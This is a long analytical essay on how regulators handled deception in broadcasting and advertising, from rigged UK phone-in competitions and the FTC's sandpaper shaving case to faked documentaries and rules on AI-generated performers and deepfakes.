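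ITV had also pledged £7.8 million in repayments and charitable donations. Goldberg's *Broadcasters Brought to Account for Questionable Behaviour* (2008) says Ofcom would have fined ITV more without that pledge. City AM's *ITV investigated by watchdog over viewer competitions* reports that ITV booked £18 million in costs from the affair. Few individuals seem to have been punished. ITV's chairman, Michael Grade, spoke of disciplinary measures and completely rebuilt training and compliance, but informitv found that no employee of ITV itself had faced significant discipline by then.

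Ofcom fined Five £300,000 over *Brainteaser*, according to 5RB's *Ofcom fines Five £300,000*, and fined Channel 4 £1.5 million over two programs. It fined the BBC £50,000 over *Blue Peter*, then another £400,000 in 2008 for faking winners and running unfair competitions on eight other programs, as The Independent reported. The largest part of the £400,000 was £115,000 for a radio show that had faked winners up to 17 times. The show was recorded in advance, so no listener could have won.

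### The outside checks

Ofcom's investigations had shown that broadcasters often didn't understand their own phone systems, so it added a license requirement as well as imposing fines. *Participation TV Part 1* (2008) announced a new condition in all the television licenses Ofcom issues, making the broadcaster responsible for what happens to a viewer's call, text or letter, whichever contractor handles it. Broadcasters must also have votes and competitions on premium-rate lines independently verified, a requirement that took effect on August 1, 2008, according to Ofcom's *Guidance to television broadcasters on verification obligations* (2008).

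Before a new program uses such lines, an outside firm must confirm that somebody has examined the whole system, from the arrival of an entry to the result. The firm then regularly reviews individual programs, tracking every entry through each stage. It reports to a named director of the broadcaster, who must tell Ofcom about any significant irregularity. The broadcaster keeps the data for at least two years. Once a year it publishes a signed statement that names the firm and says suitable procedures are in place. The statement is the only part of the scheme addressed to the public, and it need not disclose any of the firm's findings.

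Ofcom limited the checks to votes and competitions because entrants "have no way of knowing whether their entry has been processed fairly." Someone who pays for a chat line can usually tell when the service is bad, and can complain.

Only half of the 34 respondents who answered Ofcom's question about verification supported it. ITV considered it disproportionate, and others argued that broadcasters had already learned their lesson. Ofcom answered that bad practice could return and that many companies would do the checking in-house if left alone. But it let broadcasters design their own systems, backed by spot checks in the first 12 to 18 months. The BBC was exempt because it did not hold an Ofcom license, so its own governing body had to decide what to do.

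The checks later caught an error at ITV. Its outside verifier, reviewing the 2019 competitions, noticed that the number of postal entries in one draw did not match the number received. ITV then reviewed all 712 competitions it had run since 2014 and found the same fault in five more. Staff had copied figures from the wrong spreadsheet cell, which left 41,252 entries with no chance of winning. ITV reported the problem, and Ofcom ruled in *Broadcast competitions* (2020) that ITV had broken both the Broadcasting Code and its licenses.

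The checks were slow to catch the errors, the earliest of which dated from 2016. ITV kept postal entries for only six months, so by the time it found the errors, it no longer had the entrants' details for five of the six competitions. Still, these were clerical mistakes in fewer than 1% of competitions, and ITV found them itself, without a journalist or a disgruntled insider having to expose them.

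### What stopped the cheating

It is hard to credit the checks with ending the original scandal. Most of the misconduct described above had stopped by the end of March 2007, before Ofcom had fined any of these broadcasters for it and well over a year before verification became compulsory.

Press exposure and lost business are the more likely causes. Five took *Brainteaser* off the air in March 2007, when the faking came to light, and The Media Leader's *Five Gets Record Fine For Brainteaser Blunders* reports that the channel did not plan to bring the program back. A BBC investigation helped expose GMTV. ITV decided to close its quiz channel, ITV Play, and an executive called the decision "commercial", according to The Media Leader's *Ofcom announces phone in investigation*. ITV also gave up premium-rate competitions in its regional programs.

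These lines earned television about £100 million in 2005. Ofcom's consultation paper *Audience Participation in Radio Programming* (2009) explains that revenue then fell significantly as many broadcasters left the business. Broadcasters that stopped running phone-ins could no longer rig them, whether or not anyone was checking.

Radio provides a rough comparison, because Ofcom made stations responsible for their phone-ins in 2009 without requiring outside checks. Its final statement, also called *Audience Participation in Radio Programming* (2009), lists the cases it had published of breaches in radio competitions: three in 2007, 18 in 2008, and one in 2009 up to mid-October. Three more stations were caught in 2009 inviting calls during recorded programs that they presented as live. Some radio groups had introduced training and approval by senior managers, while others had no formal procedures.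 The number of cases therefore fell after 2008 without compulsory verification. But radio stations had less to gain from cheating, since many of their competitions lost money, and in at least four cases they had faked winners because too few people entered.

The fines are weak evidence too. Ofcom's *Office of Communications Section 400 Licence Fees and Penalties Accounts 2009-2010* (2010) shows that the penalties it collected fell from £8.0 million in 2008–09 to £0.4 million the next year, when no similar phone-in breaches occurred. Most of the £8.0 million was for conduct before spring 2007, so the drop largely reflects Ofcom finishing a backlog.

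Exposure probably stopped the cheating, but the case for verification is stronger for the years after the press lost interest, when it probably made cheating harder to restart. Five had already brought back its late-night phone quizzes by the time it was fined. GMTV cheated for more than three years, even though rules against unfair competitions were in force throughout the scandal. The head of the phone companies' trade association, quoted in Out-Law News' *ITV faces biggest-ever Ofcom fine over phone vote rigging*, partly blamed poor enforcement. The fines were so small beside the revenue that deterrence depended on the chance of detection, which regular outside checks raise. It is unclear how much the fines added, because they came alongside bad publicity and refunds.

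Notices to viewers could hardly have done the same job. The published terms and conditions of *Saturday Night Takeaway* already promised a random draw, and its producers ignored them. When the BBC repeated the *Blue Peter* episode, a caption said the lines were closed, although they were open and the number was still on screen, according to The Media Leader's *£50,000 Fine For BBC*. An extra notice saying the contest was fair would have been useless unless somebody had checked the claim.

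The one exception is the "lines closed" caption. On more than 30 occasions, ITV repeated interactive programs without telling viewers that the competitions had ended, and people paid to enter them. An accurate caption would have prevented most of that harm, because viewers could have acted on it immediately by not calling. These omissions continued until October 2007, months after the deliberate rigging had stopped.

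### Did viewers lose trust?

Ofcom wrote in July 2007 that the scandal had damaged viewers' trust in these programs. That is very plausible, but it is hard to say how large the damage was or whether verification repaired it. For a convincing test, pollsters would need to have asked similar samples the same question about phone-ins before March 2007, later that year, and after August 2008. No such series seems to exist. General polls about trust in broadcasters are a poor substitute because other television deceptions came to light in the same year, and any of them could have caused a fall in trust.

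Spending data are a little more informative. Radio groups' premium-rate revenue fell 12% between 2006–07 and 2007–08. The groups blamed both the scandal and the economy, and the figure does not show whether listeners had become wary or stations were offering fewer competitions.

People kept entering. The 41,252 postal entries that ITV lost came from only six competitions, and post was a small part of the total. Most of those entrants had probably never heard of the outside firm that was checking ITV's draws, though some may have trusted ITV because of it.

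## The sandpaper commercial and faked demonstrations in advertising

The quiz-show scandal made American viewers suspicious of commercials too. FTC officials said that letters complaining about deceptive television advertising rose from about 20 a month to about 1,000 after the news broke, according to *Razzmatazz Is Okay, But Hocus-Pocus Is OUT!*, a historian's paper. The agency had no power over quiz programs, but it could act against the advertisements shown with them. It appointed three people to watch television all day for trickery, as Museum of Hoaxes' *The Sandpaper Test* recounts, and in January 1960 it issued complaints against four commercials. One compared a ham in Alcoa foil with an already dry ham in ordinary wrap. Another, for a shaving cream, led to a dispute that lasted more than five years and produced the main American precedent on faked demonstrations.

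### Shaving sandpaper

In 1959 Colgate-Palmolive ran three one-minute commercials by the advertising agency Ted Bates for its Rapid Shave cream. The FTC's *In the Matter of Colgate-Palmolive Company et al* (1961) describes them shot by shot. In one, the football player Frank Gifford pulls off a sandpaper mask and rubs his stubble. The announcer promises to prove the cream's power. A hand spreads lather on what looks like coarse sandpaper, and a razor immediately cuts a clean path through the grit. A split screen then shows Gifford shaving his cheek while the hand shaves the sandpaper with the same stroke.

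The "sandpaper" was a sheet of plexiglass with sand on it. Bates had a technical excuse, because real sandpaper looked like plain colored paper on the television of the time. But real sandpaper would also have taken too long to shave in a commercial. The kind shown needed to soak for about 80 minutes first, and none of the coarse samples in evidence had come really clean after as much as an hour. Nobody disputed that Rapid Shave was a good shaving cream.

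Colgate's defense relied heavily on the word "soak". The announcer describes the test as "apply . . . soak . . . and off in a stroke", and Colgate argued that viewers would understand from "soak" that time had passed. The pauses around the word lasted no more than a second, and the picture did not fade or dissolve. The commissioners knew the word was important before they watched the commercials, and they still did not get the impression that time had passed. They reasoned that someone half watching at home would notice even less. That is a sensible inference, although the commissioners were not a representative sample of the audience.

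Bates also defended itself with full-page advertisements in seven newspapers. Its open letter compared the plexiglass to the makeup that the FTC's chairman would have to wear on television. The journalist Marvin Kitman tried the test at home, and the Museum of Hoaxes reprints his results. Twelve strokes on coarse sandpaper loosened a few bits of sand and ruined the blades. Ordinary bar soap worked just as well as the shaving cream.

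### Two orders and two refusals

An FTC hearing examiner first dismissed the complaint, finding the commercial to be harmless exaggeration. On December 29, 1961, the Commission overruled him and found two separate deceptions. The first was that Rapid Shave could not do what the commercial showed. The second was that viewers believed they had watched the cream shave sandpaper when they had not, which would have been deceptive even if the cream could do it. The Commission compared this to an advertisement for a weight-loss remedy with faked "before" and "after" photographs, which the seller could not defend by showing that the remedy worked.

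The Commission then wrote an order so broad that it seemed to forbid any undisclosed prop in a commercial. Colgate and Bates appealed to the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in New England. Writing for the court in *Colgate-Palmolive Company v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Aldrich (1962) readily upheld the first finding but set the order aside. He had asked the agency's lawyer about a celebrity who really loves a brand of iced tea but drinks colored water on camera because tea loses its color on film. The lawyer said this would be deceptive too.

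Aldrich thought the agency was wrong, and his best argument was that a prop can show a product more accurately than the product itself. Suppose a dairy's cream looks richer on television than in the jug. Filming the real cream would mislead viewers, while filming a well-chosen substitute would show them exactly what they would get. He thought viewers care about what they see on the screen, and that a prop that only corrects for the camera does them no harm.

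The FTC tried again in May 1963 with an order that covered only a "test, experiment or demonstration" that an advertiser presents as actual proof of a claim, but that is not actual proof because it uses an undisclosed prop. Aldrich (1963) rejected that order too, in a second *Colgate-Palmolive Company v. Federal Trade Commission* that December, because he could not tell what counted as a demonstration. If a soap company showed a blue sheet that looks white on screen, for example, the sheet might become a test if someone lifted it out of a washing machine. He would have forbidden only mock-ups that showed something the product could not do.

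### What the Supreme Court decided

The Supreme Court reversed Aldrich's court on April 5, 1965. Its opinion in *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co* (Warren, 1965) separates three things the commercials told viewers:

1. Rapid Shave can shave sandpaper.
2. Somebody has carried out an experiment that verifies this.
3. You are now watching that experiment for yourself.

The Court assumed that the first two claims were true and considered only the third, which was plainly false. It held that an advertiser may not give viewers the false impression that they are watching a real test when they are watching an undisclosed mock-up. This applies even if the advertiser honestly ran the test beforehand and the product passed.

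Both sides accepted that a deception had to be material. Colgate argued that only facts about the product could matter to a buyer. The Court disagreed, because earlier cases had condemned sellers who misdescribed a good product's origin or invented a testimonial for it. A shopper may reasonably want more than the seller's word, such as a celebrity's endorsement, a laboratory's certificate, or a demonstration they can see for themselves. A seller who fakes any of these defeats the shopper's attempt to be careful.

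Advertisers can still legally use props that aren't presented as proof of a product's qualities. For example, a commercial may show happy actors eating mashed potato in place of ice cream, which melts under studio lights. The same potato becomes deceptive if the announcer invites viewers to look closely at the rich texture and compare it with a rival's, because the commercial then relies on what viewers see rather than on the seller's word.

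Colgate complained that telling viewers about mock-ups would be impractical. Warren answered that if television could not show a simulated test truthfully, that would mean that television did not suit this kind of commercial, "not that the commercial must survive at all costs." The Court also held that the FTC could find a commercial deceptive without surveying the public, as it had in this case, because the agency could infer from the commercial itself that the deception would influence buyers.

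### The dissent

Justice John Marshall Harlan, joined by Justice Potter Stewart, dissented in part from the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling. He argued that the majority should have looked at what appeared on the screen rather than what happened in the studio, and asked only whether the image accurately represented the product and the claims made for it. If viewers would see the same result with real sandpaper in their own bathrooms, he could find no misrepresentation that should matter legally. Undoctored footage could also mislead viewers. White towels looked gray on the television of the day and blue ones looked sparkling white, so an advertiser could wash a white sheet in a rival's detergent, film it honestly, and leave viewers thinking that the detergent had failed.

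This is a good objection, stronger than the majority allowed. An accurate picture is more useful to a shopper than real materials in the studio. But it is hard to know whether the picture is accurate, and Rapid Shave is an awkward case for the objection because the plexiglass that solved the camera problem also hid the 80 minutes of soaking. Viewers could not tell whether it was correcting the picture or hiding the soaking. Aldrich saw this problem and suggested in 1963 that a company using a mock-up might have to produce evidence that it was faithful. That may be the best idea in the litigation, since it puts the burden on the party who knows the truth, and an honest advertiser could meet it easily.

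The Court chose disclosure, which in this case was close to a ban. The FTC had pointed out in 1961 that a commercial might not have sold much shaving cream if viewers had been told about the plexiglass. Colgate was very unlikely to pay to broadcast that disclosure, so the rule was likely to work by changing the commercials advertisers made.

### The "dramatization" caption

Advertisers found a milder term for demonstrations that use mock-ups, which they now take care to identify as "dramatizations", according to Museum of Hoaxes. By the end of the 1960s, many commercials had dropped specific, testable claims about the product and relied on emotional appeals, which left the FTC nothing to investigate. *Razzmatazz Is Okay, But Hocus-Pocus Is OUT!* treats the agency's investigations as one possible cause of that change. Fashions in advertising were changing anyway, so it would be rash to credit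 the sandpaper case with most of it.

A "dramatization" caption is much less informative than the admission the FTC had in mind. Viewers learn from it that somebody staged the scene, but not how the scene differs from a real demonstration. The same caption could appear on a completely faithful re-creation or on a scene showing something the product has never done.

Viewers also have to read the disclosure. The FTC penalized a group of Dallas car dealers $85,000 for violating an earlier order, partly over a television advertisement offering two cars for "under $200 per month". Fine print shown for two seconds disclosed that the offer applied only to leases and required a payment of $1,999. Someone who reads four words a second could read eight words in that time, if they were already looking at the fine print. A single word like "dramatization" is easier to catch, but viewers still have to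 look away from the action to see it. Studies of product placement notices suggest that many would miss it, though these studies are only a rough guide because the notices were about commercial interests, not staging.

### Marbles in the soup

In the late 1960s, photographers for the Campbell Soup Company's advertisements put clear glass marbles in the bottom of soup bowls to keep the vegetables from sinking out of sight. Heinz, a rival, reported this to the FTC, according to Today I Found Out's *That Time Campbell's Put Marbles in Their Soup* (2019). The marbles made the soup appear to contain more solid food than it did, so the pictures would have failed Harlan's test as well as the majority's. This is true even though Campbell's could say, as Colgate had, that it was only helping the camera, since a photograph of an ordinary bowl hides most of the vegetables.

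Campbell's and its agency settled. The order, in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (1970), forbade them from presenting false proof about soup or other foods, with penalties of up to $5,000 for each future violation. They paid no penalty for the original advertisements and did not admit breaking the law.

A group of law students called Students Opposing Unfair Practices, or SOUP, objected that this did nothing for people who had already seen the pictures. They asked the FTC to make Campbell's disclose the charge in future advertisements. In May 1970, the Commission refused. It agreed that it had the power to require the disclosure, but doubted that an apology in 1972 or 1973 for soup advertisements of 1968 would achieve much, and wanted to spend its money on more important cases. Commissioner Philip Elman, who had written the 1961 sandpaper opinion, objected that the agency had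 no facts about whether the false impression had lasted.

The students won the larger argument four months later, when the FTC, under a new chairman, proposed making Coca-Cola and Standard Oil of California devote a quarter of their advertising for a year to correcting earlier claims (*Corrective Advertising and the FTC*, *Michigan Law Review*, 1971). The baker of Profile bread was the first to agree to such a remedy. In its corrective commercial, the company admitted that Profile had only seven fewer calories a slice than other breads, because the slices were thinner, and that it would not make anyone lose weight. The rest of the script praised the bread's protein, vitamins and taste, and the company did not have to mention any finding of deception.

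The FTC had trouble determining whether old advertisements continue to influence people. In a case about Firestone tires, SOUP called a psychologist, who testified that advertising has to leave some trace in memory to work but could not predict how long a particular claim would last. An economist modeled advertising as losing value over time, like a machine wearing out. If 45% of the value survives each year, for instance, about 9% is left after three years. But he could not separate the effect of a false claim from that of the rest of the campaign. The hearing examiner found Firestone's advertising deceptive but refused to order a correction.

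### Volvo's reinforced car

In October 1990, Volvo ran a television commercial in which a monster truck called Bear Foot drove over a row of cars and crushed all of them except a Volvo station wagon. The commercial appeared to show a car-crushing contest in Austin, Texas, but there had been no contest, according to Deseret News' *Volvo admits staging advertisements for the car that you can believe in* (1990). The crew used three old Volvos with roofs reinforced with wood and later steel, and removed the roof supports from the other cars.

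The Texas attorney general, Jim Mattox, sued after receiving a tip. Volvo withdrew the campaign, paid the state $316,250 for its investigation, and bought space in 19 Texas newspapers and two national ones to apologize. The following August, Volvo and its agency, Scali, McCabe, Sloves, each agreed to pay $150,000 to settle with the FTC, without admitting fault. It was the first time the FTC had made an agency pay for a deceptive advertisement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volvo, Agency Fined $150,000 Each for TV Ad* (1991). Volvo paid the two authorities $466,250 in total, but the apologies probably hurt it more, because its slogan was "a car you can believe in".

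A Volvo vice president argued that the commercial dramatized a real event in Vermont in 1988. Mattox replied that a "dramatization" label would not have made it legal in Texas. The label would not have helped viewers much either. They would have learned that the crowd and the contest were staged, which was harmless. They still would not have known about the harmful part of the deception, which was that the Volvo had a steel frame inside it and the Ford next to it had no roof supports.

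Neither Campbell's nor Volvo tested the strict part of the *Colgate* rule, which bars false proof even for true claims, because both companies also misrepresented the product. Their agencies had presumably heard of the sandpaper case, which was five years old when the FTC settled over the marbles and 25 when Volvo's crew went to Austin, but knowing the rule evidently did not stop them. Even an order against a specific company does not always stop it. The FTC charged the toymaker Hasbro and its advertising agency in 1993 over television advertisements for GI Joe toys. According to EconEdLink, a teaching site, Hasbro agreed to a further penalty in 1996 after the FTC accused it of breaking the resulting order.

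Enforcement can also fail. The FTC dismissed one complaint about allegedly false antiperspirant demonstrations two and a half years after filing it (*In the Matter of Bristol-Myers Company, et al*, 1975).

### Computer-generated performers

New York has taken a different approach by requiring advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", which are computer-generated human figures, in commercials. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on December 11, 2025, and it took effect 180 days later, in June 2026. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. The law has been in effect for only about six months, so there has been little time to see whether anyone will enforce it.

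The duty falls on whoever creates the advertisement. The New York State Broadcasters Association's *Governor Hochul Signs "Synthetic Performers" AI Legislation Into Law With Broadcast Protections* (2025) explains how this protects its members, who helped shape the bill. A station that airs an agency's commercial is not liable for a missing label. It is liable only for commercials it makes itself, and only if it knowingly uses a synthetic performer. This is sensible because the creator knows how the picture was made and the station often does not. The FTC made a similar allowance for Bates in 1963, giving the agency a defense if it neither knew nor had reason to know that a client's test used a prop.

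The law exempts audio-only advertisements on radio and podcasts, and it does not count translating a commercial into another language as using a synthetic performer. It does not specify the label's wording. The broadcasters think the law may even cover a cartoon man like Mr. Clean. They also expect the Justice Department to examine it, because President Trump issued an executive order against state AI rules on the day Hochul signed the law.

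Britain's Advertising Standards Authority, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, applies its existing rules against misleading advertising to AI-made advertisements. Under those rules, an AI-generated kitchen behind a real bottle of detergent would raise no special problem, but an advertisement for skin cream might well raise one if it presented an AI-generated face with flawless skin as the cream's result.

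Two invented commercials for a floor cleaner show the difference between the two approaches. In the first, an AI-generated woman smiles and says the floor looks lovely. In the second, an actor pours the cleaner onto a real floor, and AI-generated footage shows a stain dissolving. New York requires a label on the first, though it probably misleads nobody about the cleaner, but not on the second, because the only person in it is real. The *Colgate* rule requires disclosure in the second but not in the first, unless the advertiser passes the woman off as a real customer, which would be a false testimonial.

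On this comparison, the materiality test is better targeted. It also has no exemption for radio and does not require labels on cartoons. Its great disadvantage is that someone has to apply it case by case. The FTC needed more than five years to win the sandpaper case, and the commercial had stopped airing before the first hearing. A small agency could decide many times a year whether a performer is synthetic, because that question is much simpler.

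The Supreme Court's reasoning also offers some support for New York's approach. Drawing on older cases, Warren accepted that the public may choose goods for reasons of "caprice" or "fashion" and is entitled to get what it chooses. If enough shoppers would avoid a brand because it had replaced its actors with software, the use of a synthetic performer could be material even though it doesn't affect the product. Someone would have to show this, though, and it is probably truer of a fashion brand than of a floor cleaner, whereas a legislature that requires the label everywhere assumes it is true of every product.

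Either way, someone has to find out how the commercial was made. Heinz knew how soup behaves in a bowl, and Mattox had a tip. Volvo's stunt required a truck driver, people to reinforce the roofs, a film crew and a crowd, any of whom might have talked. One person with a video generator could now make the same commercial in an afternoon without any of those witnesses.

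## Staged and mistaken footage in British factual programs

Documentary makers stage scenes too, and British regulators used to deal with this partly by requiring labels. In the 1990s, commercial channels had to follow the ITC's Programme Code. Section 3.1 covered respect for the truth, and section 3.7 required an on-screen label on reconstructions in factual programs. Ofcom, the ITC's successor, relies on a more general test of whether a program misleads its audience, and now applies that test to AI-generated material.

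### "The Connection"

On October 15, 1996, the ITV network showed *The Connection*, a documentary that claimed to expose a new route for smuggling heroin from Colombia to Britain. It included an interview with the leader of a drug cartel at a secret location and followed a courier who appeared to fly to London with drugs and get through customs. Carlton UK Productions made the film. Central Independent Television, a station in the same group, held the license and was responsible for the film.

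Little of this was real. The ITC (1998) found that the cartel leader was a retired bank cashier with minor drug connections, and that the secret location was the producer's hotel bedroom. The smugglers were acting, and their heroin was candy. No cartel had arranged the courier's trip, and the producer had paid for the ticket. The courier never left Colombia on the opening flight shown. The crew filmed the rest of the journey six months later, without any drugs, and officials at Heathrow detained the courier and sent them home.

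Viewers could not have checked any of this themselves. The Irish Times' *Station fined £2m for fake TV report* credits an investigation by *The Guardian* with exposing the film in 1998, more than a year after the broadcast. Carlton also held its own inquiry, and the ITC drew on the findings.

The ITC alleged eleven breaches and upheld ten, all of which Central admitted. The eleventh was the only one that concerned just a missing label. The ITC had suspected that a raid on the cartel leader's house was an unlabeled reconstruction, but Carlton's inquiry concluded that it was not a reconstruction, and the ITC agreed.

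A label could not have fixed much of the rest of the film. A "reconstruction" caption might have covered the actors and the two-part flight, but not the heroin route, for which there was no evidence, or the claim that the crew had risked their lives. It also would not have helped a man in Manchester whom the film treated unfairly by showing a drug raid on his home. Captions on every staged scene would have left the film with almost nothing to expose. In theory the code let Central either label the scenes or leave them out, but, as with Colgate's plexiglass, the labels would have removed the reason for making the film.

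In December 1998, 26 months after the broadcast, the ITC fined Central £2 million. The only earlier fine on a conventional channel had been £500,000, in 1994, for giving products too much prominence on a daytime show. Central also had to broadcast an apology in wording the ITC approved. The ITC told the parent company that it had seriously considered shortening Central's license and would not hesitate to do so for similarly serious breaches in any other program. The last Carlton employee involved in the film had announced his resignation the day before. The fine went to the Treasury, so neither viewers nor the man in Manchester received any of it.

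Sir Robin Biggam, the ITC's chairman, partly blamed the industry's working practices. Broadcasters were replacing permanent staff with freelancers, some people in key jobs had little television experience, and crews filmed far from their managers. Any labeling rule depends on the person who knows a scene is staged telling the person who approves the captions, and a freelancer hoping for more work has good reason to keep quiet.

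The code also applied only to what was broadcast. *The Guardian* had accused Central of falsely advertising an earlier documentary as containing an exclusive interview with Fidel Castro, but the ITC could not act because the claim had appeared only in publicity.

Soon afterwards the ITC fined Channel 4 £150,000 over *Too Much Too Young: Chickens*, a documentary about young male prostitutes in Glasgow. The Media Leader's *ITC Fines Channel 4 For Fake Chickens* reports that parts of it were fake and that it broke section 3.7(i), one of the code's rules on reconstructions. The fine was about a thirteenth of Central's. The ITC had said that Central's penalty reflected how ambitious its film's claims were and how thoroughly it had deceived viewers, which probably explains some of the difference. Channel 4 had shown *Chickens* in September 1997, before *The Guardian* exposed *The Connection*, so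 the case doesn't show that the larger fine failed as a deterrent.

### From labels to a general test

Ofcom's main rule on deception in factual programs is Rule 2.2, in *Section two* of its Broadcasting Code. Under this rule, factual programs and other portrayals of factual matters "must not materially mislead the audience." The rule does not mention reconstructions or captions. Producers often should caption a staged scene, but the caption is only one of the things that shape viewers' understanding of the program.

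Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section 2* (2017) narrows Rule 2.2 considerably. Ofcom will not consider a complaint that a program outside the news was merely inaccurate. News comes under a separate rule requiring due accuracy, and fictional news bulletins come under Rule 2.10. For other factual programs, Ofcom looks at the context, the editorial approach and the nature of the misleading material, and above all at the harm or offense the material caused or could cause. A history program that misdated a battle by a year would probably not break Rule 2.2, but a consumer program that faked a smoke alarm's failure probably would, because a viewer might throw away a working alarm.

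The same guidance gives sensible advice about warnings in programs that make claims about health or money, and it applies fairly well to captions about staging. A single message at the beginning or end of a long program may not be enough. A message that scrolls across the screen throughout may lose some of its effect because viewers see it too often. A warning is likely to achieve much less when the program strongly contradicts it. Ofcom leaves broadcasters to decide how much warning to give.

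According to Wilkins (2025), in *BBC's Panorama documentary "Gaza"*, Ofcom split the test into two questions in 2025: whether the program was misleading, and then whether this had caused or could have caused harm. Ofcom counts damage to the audience's trust as harm, so the second question rules out little besides trivial complaints. Almost any substantial deception in a documentary could damage trust once people heard about it, so a broadcaster that has misled people about something important will find it hard to argue that no harm was possible.

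### A video game and the wrong riot

ITV's *Exposure: Gaddafi and the IRA*, broadcast on September 26, 2011, examined Libya's links with the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which had fought a long armed campaign against British rule in Northern Ireland. One clip, captioned "IRA Film 1988", seemed to show IRA members trying to shoot down a British Army helicopter. The clip came from the video game *Arma 2*, as Press Gazette reported in *ITV rapped over using 'IRA footage' from video game*. Twenty-six people complained to Ofcom, according to a news story preserved by News Sniffer.

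According to Journalism.co.uk's *Ofcom: ITV errors 'significant breach of audience trust'*, ITV had meant to use footage of a real incident shown in 1989 on another series, *The Cook Report*. The director wanted a fuller and better version, watched the game clip online, and later misremembered it as the same footage. A member of ITV's compliance team questioned the clip but was assured that it showed the right event. Nobody compared it with the 1989 program, an omission ITV blamed on deadline pressure.

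The program also showed police clashing with rioters in footage it described as filmed in the Ardoyne area of Belfast in July 2011. Viewers noticed that the police vehicles were the wrong type for that date. A local historian had supplied the footage, which showed a riot in the same area years earlier. ITV had trusted him because he had provided archive film to other broadcasters, but Ofcom ruled that this was not good enough.

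Ofcom ruled in January 2012, about four months after the broadcast. Slugger O'Toole's *OFCOM finds against ITV's computer game slip* reproduces the main reasoning. Ofcom accepted that the potential harm was arguably limited, because neither event was central to the film, the press had already covered both events widely, and the clips supported no new allegation against anyone. It still found a breach of Rule 2.2, because viewers of a serious current affairs program had been wrong about what they were watching. ITV had apologized, removed the program from its catch-up service and changed its procedures. Ofcom does not appear to have fined ITV.

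This program is a good test of origin labels because one of its clips was computer-generated and the other was genuine. Rule 2.2 covered both, but an "AI-generated" label would have applied to neither, since *Arma 2* used conventional graphics software. A broader "computer-generated" label would have applied to the helicopter clip but not to the riot clip, which was real footage with the wrong date.

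A duty on ITV to label the helicopter clip would have failed simply because the director believed it was real. Someone would have had to mark the file before it reached him, in a way that survived copying. The clip's online label seems to have made things worse. Ofcom remarked that, apart from how the footage was labeled online, it was unclear what the program makers had done to verify it. If they relied on that label, it misled them and, through them, the audience.

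### What the BBC left out

On February 17, 2025, the BBC showed *Gaza: How to Survive a Warzone*, which followed four children and several adults through the war. International journalists could not enter Gaza, so the production company, HOYO Films, relied on local crews. The program did not mention that its 13-year-old narrator was the son of the deputy minister of agriculture in the government run by Hamas, which Britain bans as a terrorist organization. The BBC withdrew the film from its streaming service within days, after the connection came to light.

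According to BBC News' *BBC Gaza documentary a 'serious' breach of rules, Ofcom says*, the BBC's own review found that three people at HOYO had known about the father's job but nobody at the BBC had. The review placed most of the responsibility on HOYO. It also criticized BBC staff for not being active enough in their early checks and for airing the program when some of their questions had been answered only partly or not at all.

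Ofcom let the BBC investigate itself first, then opened its own investigation on July 14, the day the BBC published its review. Press Gazette reports that Ofcom received 34 complaints. Ofcom (2025) formally counted 20 of them because the complainants had already gone through the BBC's own process. In October, Ofcom found that the omission had materially misled the audience. Although HOYO had kept the information from the BBC, Ofcom held the BBC responsible because it had editorial control over what it broadcast.

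Ofcom objected that viewers treated the narrator as a trusted guide and might have judged his commentary differently if they had known who his father was. The Supreme Court had reasoned similarly about the sandpaper commercial. Ofcom's reasoning did not depend on staged footage, and Ofcom did not suggest that the narrator had described anything falsely. The BBC's review saw no evidence that his family had influenced the film.

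No label about how the program was made could have dealt with this, because the footage was genuine and neither "reconstruction" nor "AI-generated" would have been true. One sentence of narration about the father would have been enough. But producers can't list in advance every fact about a contributor that might matter. A father who is a deputy agriculture minister in a government at war obviously matters, but a cousin in a junior clerical job might not. Under Rule 2.2, the broadcaster must judge which facts to disclose, and Ofcom then makes its own judgment after the broadcast.

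Ofcom's *Decision* (2025) required the BBC to broadcast a statement of Ofcom's findings on BBC2 at 9 p.m. on Monday, November 17, exactly nine months after the original program aired on the same channel at the same hour. It was Ofcom's first sanction against the BBC since 2009. Using the same slot was probably the best available way to reach the original audience, but many of the people watching that night would not have been watching in February.

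It is unclear whether the affair changed what viewers thought of the BBC. Ofcom (2025) reported in November that 83% of British adults used the BBC's services each week, but that figure covers the year to March 2025, so nearly all of it predates the broadcast and all of it predates the ruling. It also measures use, and people may keep watching a broadcaster they trust a little less. Ofcom wrote only that the omission had the potential to erode trust, and its evidence supported no stronger claim.

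### The same rule and AI

Ofcom's first prominent encounter with AI-generated television was a comic deepfake, or AI-made imitation, of Queen Elizabeth II, which Channel 4 showed on Christmas Day 2020. The fake Queen mocked the royal family and danced on a table. BBC News' *Channel 4 Deepfake Queen complaints dropped by Ofcom* reports that 354 people complained about decency. Ofcom took no action because it considered that Channel 4 had made the manipulation clear and had used it to raise a question about trust in what people see online.

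On April 3, 2023, Ofcom set out its position in a two-page note to broadcasters, Ofcom's *Synthetic media (including deepfakes) in broadcast programming*. Synthetic media means video, images, text or sound that AI has wholly or partly generated. Ofcom identified three risks:

1. Journalists may struggle to authenticate footage they find online.
2. Audiences may stop trusting real footage, or may come to harm because they do not realize that something is a deepfake.
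3. A deepfake of a real person may treat that person unfairly or invade their privacy.

Ofcom was confident that the code already dealt with all of these. Rule 2.2 covers misleading factual programs, Section Five covers the accuracy of news, and Sections Seven and Eight protect the people programs portray. Ofcom advised broadcasters to consider whether their checks needed updating but did not require them to label anything. Antoniou (2023) adds in *Ofcom guidance to broadcasters on synthetic media* that context and the public interest can justify departing from some of these rules, so a broadcaster could argue for a deepfake with a serious purpose.

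Channel 4 tested this approach on October 20, 2025, when its current affairs series *Dispatches* broadcast *Will AI Take My Job?* The presenter appeared throughout the program, seemed to report from several locations, and told viewers at the end that she did not exist. The Independent's *Channel 4's Dispatches claims to be the first to use AI presenter* gives her name as Aisha Gaban. An AI fashion company had generated her face, voice and movements for the producers, Kalel Productions.

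Channel 4 maintained that the film complied fully with its AI guidelines, which include a commitment to tell audiences when it uses AI. It met that commitment for viewers who watched to the end, but anyone who switched off ten minutes early had no reason to doubt that they had seen a real reporter on location. Channel 4's guidance for producers, *Viewer trust*, is stricter than its press release. If a program suggests that footage shows real events as they happened, the footage must do so, and producers must make it clear to viewers when footage does not.

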